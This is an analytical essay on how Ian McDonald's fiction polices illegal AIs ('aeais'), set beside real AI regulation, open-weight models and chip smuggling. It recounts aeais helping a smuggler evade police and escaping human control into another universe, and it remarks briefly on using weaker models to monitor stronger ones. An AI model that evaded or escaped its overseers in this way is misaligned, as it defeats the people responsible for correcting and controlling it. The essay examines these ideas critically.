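Most of the searching happens at airports and railway stations. At Varanasi station, officers wave their palmers over every passenger who leaves the platform. The narrator is sure the scans could reveal the processors in her skull. Ashok has assured her that the protein chips show up only at the highest resolution, and that nobody will look twice at a girl who seems to be travelling to find a husband.

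He is right for a long time because the officers also judge people by appearance, which mostly helps them catch nervous amateurs. Scanning everyone fixes this, but a crowd soon backs up along the platform.

The extent of house searches is harder to judge. According to rumours in Delhi, Krishna Cops are searching house to house and the government is preparing to monitor the files on people's palmers. The one raid that McDonald describes targets a single suspect, and the police have an arrest warrant.

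The officers have armed police and fast robots with blades for pursuit. The narrator also assumes that "hunter aeais" are looking for her. Excommunication is at least partly done with software, since Ashok fears that the police will land in his garden with "excommunication ware". The officers at Delhi station also carry guns that can kill both humans and aeais. Such a gun is practical when a person is carrying the aeai on her hand or in her head, but it also makes it easy for an officer to kill the carrier as well as the aeai.

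Irenees likens the Krishna Cops to "encounter specialists", Indian police officers known for killing suspects in shoot-outs, some allegedly staged. The comparison fits how the police deal with Ashok's agent in Varanasi.

### Ashok's courier

The narrator becomes a smuggler because she has nowhere to go. She has fled her husband, a genetically engineered man of twenty with the body of a ten-year-old boy. The agency that arranged the marriage will not have her back, and people in her village think she brings bad luck. Ashok takes her in, then offers her a job.

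Ashok wants her because he believes nobody else could endure a second mind in their head. As a child she coped with being a goddess by splitting herself in two, and she still hears voices that she calls demons. He tells her this is a talent, not an illness, which is kind but also convenient for him. She later decides that he only wanted her for her "sickness".

Two surgeons open the narrator's skull aboard a converted gas carrier off the coast of Kerala, outside territorial waters, and send in tiny robots, which build the processors throughout her brain. After six weeks' recovery she returns to Delhi, where Ashok loads an aeai by touching a gloved finger to her forehead. In Varanasi his agent removes it the same way.

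She makes the trip many times. Her cargoes include accountants, tax consultants, database controllers and "machine-soldiers". The machine-soldiers would presumably worry any government, whatever their level. After she sees Krishna Cops at Delhi station, Ashok varies her route. She flies, takes trains and overnight buses, and waits at the border in a chauffeured Mercedes among the trucks.

On one flight the narrator notices a young man two rows ahead who keeps checking his breast pocket. He is carrying two or so illegal aeais on a palmer. When Krishna Cops close in on him at passport control in Varanasi, he runs across the arrivals hall towards the doors, and they draw their guns. The narrator keeps her head down, shows her papers to an immigration officer and walks out with her own cargo. The hall falls silent behind her, and she never learns what happened to him.

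With the ban about to pass in Awadh, Ashok asks her to make one last run and loads five aeais into her at once. She asks three times whether it is safe before he nods. She then spends most of a day trying to make sense of five new views of the world, while he paces and waits for police robots to come over the wall. He promises to meet her in Varanasi in a week.

More Krishna Cops than she has ever seen are waiting at Varanasi station, with police and robots behind them. Others close off the far end of the platform. One of the aeais she is smuggling, the architectural renderer, saves her. It once made a model of the station and remembers a drain under a hatch behind a tea stall. She crawls through sewage beneath the tracks and comes out in a lagoon where pigs are feeding. Unlike smuggled rifles, aeais can help their smuggler escape, and the police who hunt them have to expect this.

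She goes to meet Ashok's agent in a street of garland makers, but the police are there first. The agent jumps from a balcony, swings down on a washing line and runs. A robot chases the agent through the flowers and cuts off her head. A television report presents the operation as a gesture of friendship between Awadh and Bharat, and cuts away just before the robot strikes. The report ends with Ashok in handcuffs in Delhi.

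The narrator empties Ashok's bank account and leaves Varanasi in an unlicensed taxi. She expects the police to be watching the main stations, so she takes country buses to a small border post, where the officer waves her into Nepal without looking at her identity card. She keeps the five aeais and, at the end, is heading for the mountains, where she plans to settle and use them to heal people and mend machines.

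After the young man's arrest at the airport, the narrator says that policing the airports and stations is like trying to hold back the Ganga (the Ganges) "with your fingers". Her own experience supports this, since the checkpoints never stop her, even on the day when officers scan everyone. But she says it before the raids, when the police put Ashok out of business by going after him and his agent. McDonald never explains how the police found them. An ordinary criminal investigation succeeds where the scans fail, but five aeais still get out of the country.

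### Mr. Nandha's gods

Shenoy explains that Mr. Nandha, in *River of Gods*, catches aeais with more powerful aeais named after the Hindu deities Saraswati, Ganesha, Kali and Indra. He does not rely on checkpoints, but he does carry a "god gun", which, like the guns in Delhi, works on both people and machines.

The police have good reason to use aeais, since a human officer could not follow software through a network at the speed it moves. But if Mr. Nandha's aeais are more powerful than the illegal ones he hunts, they ought to be illegal too. The state may have exempted them, or they may be specialised weapons, powerful at tracking and deleting software but no better than a legal aeai at passing for a person.

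If the state has exempted itself, the ban only determines who may own the most capable aeais. The public must then trust the police to control theirs and keep them from being stolen. The method also works only while the police have the stronger aeai. Researchers who use one AI model to monitor another often choose an older, weaker model as the monitor because they have more reason to trust it. Mr. Nandha instead uses a stronger one, which gives him more power but is somewhat less safe.

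The novel shows what can go wrong when a state depends on machines. Aj, a young woman looking for her parents, can control robots, and she stops a robot army by raising her hand. A police force that sends robots to make its arrests would be helpless against her.

Mr. Nandha fails to stop the Generation Threes. An energy company in Varanasi has been trying to draw power from other universes, and the aeais use its work to escape into a universe of their own, where no human police can follow. Their escape removes the danger the Hamilton Acts were meant to prevent, but the police contributed to it only by making Earth unsafe for aeais.

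### Whether excommunication is killing

A reader's review on LibraryCat quotes a scene in which Mr. Nandha arrives at a factory after a worker has run out in panic, shouting about a djinn. Mr. Nandha privately rejects the word and thinks of the thing inside as a "non-material replicator", in the same class as jokes, rumours and nursery rhymes. On this view, excommunication is no more a killing than suppressing a rumour. The view also suggests that his job is hopeless, because silencing one person who knows a joke does not get rid of it.

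In his Strange Horizons review, Mark Teppo calls it ironic that Mr. Nandha, who works with digital gods every day, "fails to acknowledge the sacred nature of what he pursues" and sees only a threat to his world. The review also describes an interview in which an aeai tells the journalist Najia Askarzadah that it is made of memory, and asks how that differs from her own identity. Teppo wonders whether such a thing is "alive". If it is alive as a person is, Mr. Nandha has been executing aeais without trial.

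Teppo doesn't go that far, and asks the same question about the nation of India. A nation may be alive in some sense, but not in a sense that would make dissolving it murder. An aeai's moral status depends on whether it can suffer or has a life that it values. Having memories doesn't settle that, since a diary holds memories too.

"The Little Goddess" offers little more evidence. On the night train, the narrator hears her five aeais chattering, "surprised to discover each other". That sounds like five minds, but she heard voices in her head long before the surgery, so some of the surprise may be her own.

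A defender of the Acts could concede that some aeais may be persons and still support the ban. Grant says the American government fears that aeais might destroy humanity. If they might, a government cannot wait for philosophers to agree on what is alive. It also could not arrest and try a Generation Three, because no prison would hold a mind spread across a worldwide network.

This reply is strong for the Generation Threes but much weaker for an aeai on a smuggler's palmer, which the police could switch off and lock in a cupboard. If people later conclude that the stored aeai was a person, they can run it again, whereas excommunication cannot be undone. Somebody might steal it, but police forces already keep guns and drugs as evidence, and the risk of theft seems a poor reason to destroy something that may be a person.

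### What real enforcement can reach

Ashok's aeais behave more like animals than software. When his agent takes one out of the narrator's head, no copy stays behind, and Ashok never mentions keeping one. No one explains why he doesn't send them to Varanasi over the network.

A real smuggler could send an AI model abroad over an ordinary internet connection, without a courier, and still have the original. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Police who destroyed one copy could not tell how many were left.

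Many developers publish their models' parameters, so that anyone can download and run the models. The best of these *open-weight* models are now Chinese and only some months behind the strongest models in the world. After thousands of people have downloaded a model, neither the developer nor a government can recall it. If a country passed the Hamilton Acts today, its police would have to search private computers for files that anyone could download again from abroad.

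Large models need expensive hardware, which the police can look for. They could easily find a company that served a banned model to millions of customers, but would struggle to find someone who ran a small model at home.

Training a model is easier to police than copying one. To build a leading model, a developer needs at least tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors can count the chips, and satellites can photograph the buildings. Unlike a file, a chip can be in only one place at a time, so a smuggler loses every chip the authorities seize.

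But people smuggle chips too. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in May 2025 there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. According to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026), Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing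 by Huang or the company. Huang's admission matters because Nvidia is better placed than most to know where its products go and has a commercial reason to play the problem down.

Controls on training are still useful even if some chips are smuggled. A few hundred chips are enough to run a model for many users, but a developer would need tens of thousands to train a leading one. Gathering that many in one or a few places and supplying them with power is much harder to hide than a girl on a train.

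American state laws on advanced AI rely on reporting by developers, not on hunting like that of the Krishna Cops. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within fifteen days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them seventy-two hours to report a critical safety incident. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

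Fines of that size would hardly deter a company that stood to gain a great deal by hiding an incident, though bad publicity and the risk of an employee speaking out might. Both laws work best on firms that have an office, a reputation and staff who might report them. Neither requires anything of a person who downloads an open-weight model, and neither makes any official responsible for finding a stolen one.
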